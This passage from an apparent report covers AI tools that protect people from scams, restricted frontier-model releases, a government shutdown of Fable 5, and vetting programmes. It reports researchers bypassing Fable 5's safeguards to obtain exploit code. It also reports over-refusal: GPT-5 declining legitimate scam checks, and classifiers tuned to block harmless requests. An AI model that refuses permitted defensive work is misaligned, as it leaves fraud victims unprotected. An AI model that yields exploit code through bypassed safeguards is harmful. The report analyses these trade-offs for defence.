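Later that month OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Two White House offices had asked for the limit while the government worked out how to test new models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, but objected to making this standard because it "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises,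 cyber defenders". ChatGPT users began to get the model on 9 July, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here, with a trio of options* (2026).

The latest restriction comes from Anthropic. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable ones. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the pause will last until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic has separately delayed training its next model, which doesn't affect the models people can use now.

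Nearly all of this concerns hacking, which affects scams indirectly. Criminals use stolen data to make their stories convincing, and in the SEA simulations scams succeeded much more often when the scammer knew private details such as medical records. Mythos Preview found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. When the partners fix such flaws, everyone who updates their phone or computer benefits, even without access to the model. But many scams involve no hacking. The man who called Del Mastro needed only her phone number, a story and a voice like her daughter's.

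### The Fable 5 shutdown

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

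Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains what had alarmed the government. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. The company has an obvious interest in making the bypass look minor, but others can repeat the test because many of the models were already public.

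Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

Although the dispute was about hacking, the order stopped every use of Fable 5, including checking a suspicious email. A defensive agent that relied entirely on it would have stopped working that evening. An agent that could switch to another model would have lost little, because the order didn't affect Anthropic's other models. An open-weight model on the user's own computer would have kept running. Anyone who builds a defensive agent on a company's model therefore needs a fallback, and should have the agent tell its user when it loses access to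 its main model. Otherwise the user may take a lack of warnings to mean that nothing is wrong.

If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, only Americans would have kept access to Fable 5. The shutdown would have been less disruptive overall, but more unequal. A pensioner in Lyon, for example, could have lost part of her protection against fraud because of an American decision about hacking.

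### Refusals that block defensive use

Public models sometimes refuse to check a scam message. GPT-5 refused about 4%, or several thousand, of the scam exchanges that Lu and Butler submitted through OpenAI's commercial interface. It mistook far more scams for honest messages, so refusals were the smaller problem. Someone who gets a refusal at least knows that the message is unchecked. But a background monitor might treat a refusal as the absence of an alarm, so it needs to tell the user separately when it could not check a message.

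Assistants may also refuse to help the people who most need it. A blackmail message that threatens to publish sexual pictures contains the kind of language that content filters detect, and the victim may be too ashamed to show it to a relative. Developers could test this guess by comparing refusal rates for blackmail, romance scams and fake parcel notices.

Safeguards against hacking can also block harmless requests. A week before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, no AI developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for a public model with such hacking ability. For Fable 5, it gave up some precision for strength by deliberately setting the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, with a larger safety margin than for any earlier model. The classifier it added after the shutdown blocks even more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

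Most scam checks have nothing to do with hacking, but some do. For example, South Korean criminals use malicious apps to redirect victims' calls, and an assistant that takes such an app apart does much the same work as someone who wants to copy it. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, an older model. This is sensible for defence because the user gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of none. Anthropic adjusted its safeguards again when it released Fable 5.1 in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), so harmless requests may now get through more often or less often than in June.

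Several defences against fraud also need a model that will write scams. In the Chinese training experiment, GPT-4o played a scammer, and SCRIPTMIND predicts the caller's next line. A request to write a scam looks much the same whether it comes from a worried daughter or a criminal. OpenAI describes the same ambiguity in requests to find vulnerabilities in code, which could come from the code's owner or a thief.

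Today's models don't seem to refuse requests to simulate fraud very often, since GPT-5.4 played the scammer throughout the SEA tests. Stricter models would probably hinder honest researchers more than criminals, who can switch to an open-weight model and remove its refusals. Developers could offset this with a vetting programme for fraud researchers, like the ones for security researchers.

### Small defenders and the value of a head start

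The R Street Institute argues that restricting the strongest models hurts defenders, because attackers can use open-weight models without permission and some of these already do much of what the restricted ones do. It cites a test by Aisle, a security company, in which all eight models tested detected a flaw that Anthropic had used to demonstrate its Mythos model. One of the eight had only 3.6 billion active parameters and cost 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). But Aisle gave the models the relevant code, and recognising a flaw there is easier than finding it in a whole operating system.

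R Street also objects that companies and officials now choose who gets access, and that big firms get it first. By early June, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. Small banks have less influence over these decisions, and their customers have none. Criminals can use open-weight models or buy access from someone who has passed the vetting.

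Anthropic replies that releasing a model like Mythos to everyone would help attackers before defenders had fixed their software. Its partners used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. Confirming and reporting flaws and distributing fixes now takes longer than finding them. If every criminal had had the same model on the first day, they could have exploited many of those flaws while fixes were still in progress. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months, and said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need access to the best tools.

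Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, compare restricted release to a quarantine because it gives defenders time but doesn't protect them by itself. They estimate from past trends that open-weight models trail the leading ones by about eight months. Hospitals and water companies will waste that time if they only get access to a model, because they don't have the staff to turn it into a working defence. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want governments to decide who needs help first, pay for ready-made tools and send engineers to install them. Anthropic has begun to do some of this by building Mythos 5 into security products that defenders already use (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*).

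Individuals are an extreme case of the defender Ee and Kraprayoon describe, because they have no technical staff and no time to learn a new tool. Even open access to the strongest model would not help Del Mastro much unless someone had already built it into her phone.

The rules for vetted access show that individuals are not the main intended users. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which the company expanded in October, individuals can apply only for the lowest of three levels. They need a paid plan, a government photo ID and a description of their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to answer within two days, which is quick for a professional but too slow for someone on the phone with a scammer.

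Companies would also have trouble building a defensive agent on the vetted models. Anthropic accepts applications for defensive products only if customers can't direct the model or see its raw output, and if the company lets Anthropic retain data. A tool that scanned a suspicious app and returned a verdict might qualify, but an assistant that people could talk to would not yet. An ordinary scam check doesn't need the vetted models, so these rules would rarely matter unless the agent also analysed malicious software.

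The case for restricting release to give defenders a head start is weaker for fraud than for hacking. A software company can fix a flaw once and send the repair to every customer, but no update can remove parents' wish to rescue their children, which scammers exploit. The extra time would still help if banks and phone companies used it to build protections that don't depend on recognising AI, such as Google's fake call detection.

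### Whether the defender needs a model as strong as the attacker's

In hacking, attackers and defenders often search the same code for the same flaw, so a defender with a weaker model may find it too late. Fraud is different because the scammer has to invent a story that holds together under questioning, while a defensive agent only has to notice that a stranger wants money and secrecy, or get someone to check the story. If a scammer claims that the target's daughter is in Mexico and needs money, a more capable model can make the story more convincing, but a call to the daughter can still show that it is false.

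Experiments mostly suggest that an assistant can defend people well without the strongest model. In simulations by Wachowiak and colleagues, wardens that used the weakest models did almost as well as those that used the strongest. After training, two models small enough to run on a phone recognised scammers posing as prosecutors at least as well as GPT-4o did without that training. In a study by Kumar and colleagues, judges improved far more when they could see the source material than when the researchers switched to a stronger model.

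A gap in model capability matters more when the agent can spend money. In the Chinese SEA tests, a small open-weight model fell for more than twice as many scams as GPT-6, even after the small model had special training. But a spending cap at the bank would limit the losses of either model's owner.

Much stronger persuaders could weaken the case for using small models as defenders. Wardens look for pressure, but Gemini mostly didn't need it in Google DeepMind's experiments, and a better persuader might not use any. It could also make more factual claims than a small model could check.

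If a defensive assistant runs on an open-weight model, a criminal could use his own copy to train a persuasive AI to get past it. An assistant on a company's servers is harder to practise against, because the company can limit the number of attempts and close suspicious accounts, but the user then has to send private conversations to the company.

The warden simulations covered advisers somewhat stronger than the warden, but not advisers several generations ahead or trained to get past that particular warden. If persuasion keeps improving in this way, the users who can't upgrade will be worst off, including those whose phones are too old for the newest on-device model.

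Current restrictions do little to limit persuasive ability. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model and that their scores differ only on tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. On one test of scientific work, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. A person checking a suspicious message with Fable therefore probably loses nothing by not having Mythos. A dishonest seller can also use Fable, except for requests it refuses.

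Developers could also restrict unusually persuasive models, since their safety frameworks track persuasion, as Ee and Kraprayoon point out. Keeping such a model from the public would delay its use by criminals, perhaps by eight months if open-weight models continue to lag by their usual margin. But the approved users would probably be companies, many of which sell to the public. Their customers would then face a model more persuasive than any assistant they could get for themselves. Anthropic's vetting programmes currently cover security work and life sciences research. A programme for persuasive models would need a firm rule against using them on customers.

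Price already limits individuals more than vetting does. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 to paying subscribers, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the developer price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A ten-minute call is about 2,000 tokens. If the model read the call once and gave 20 verdicts of 50 tokens each, monitoring it would cost about 6 cents, or about $20 a year at one such call a day. The real bill would be higher, because the model would have to reread parts of the call and might reason at length before each verdict. By comparison, authorised payment scams cost the average British adult about £6.50 a year.

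A cheaper design would have a small model on the phone monitor everything and send a conversation to a stronger public model only when it couldn't classify it confidently. Doing this for one call in 50 would cut the $20 to about 40 cents. Those conversations would have to leave the phone, though, and when Anthropic released Fable 5 it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse. The phone could ask the user's permission each time, or send a summary without names. A scam that the small model didn't flag would never reach the stronger one, so the designer would have to set the small model to send conversations quite often.
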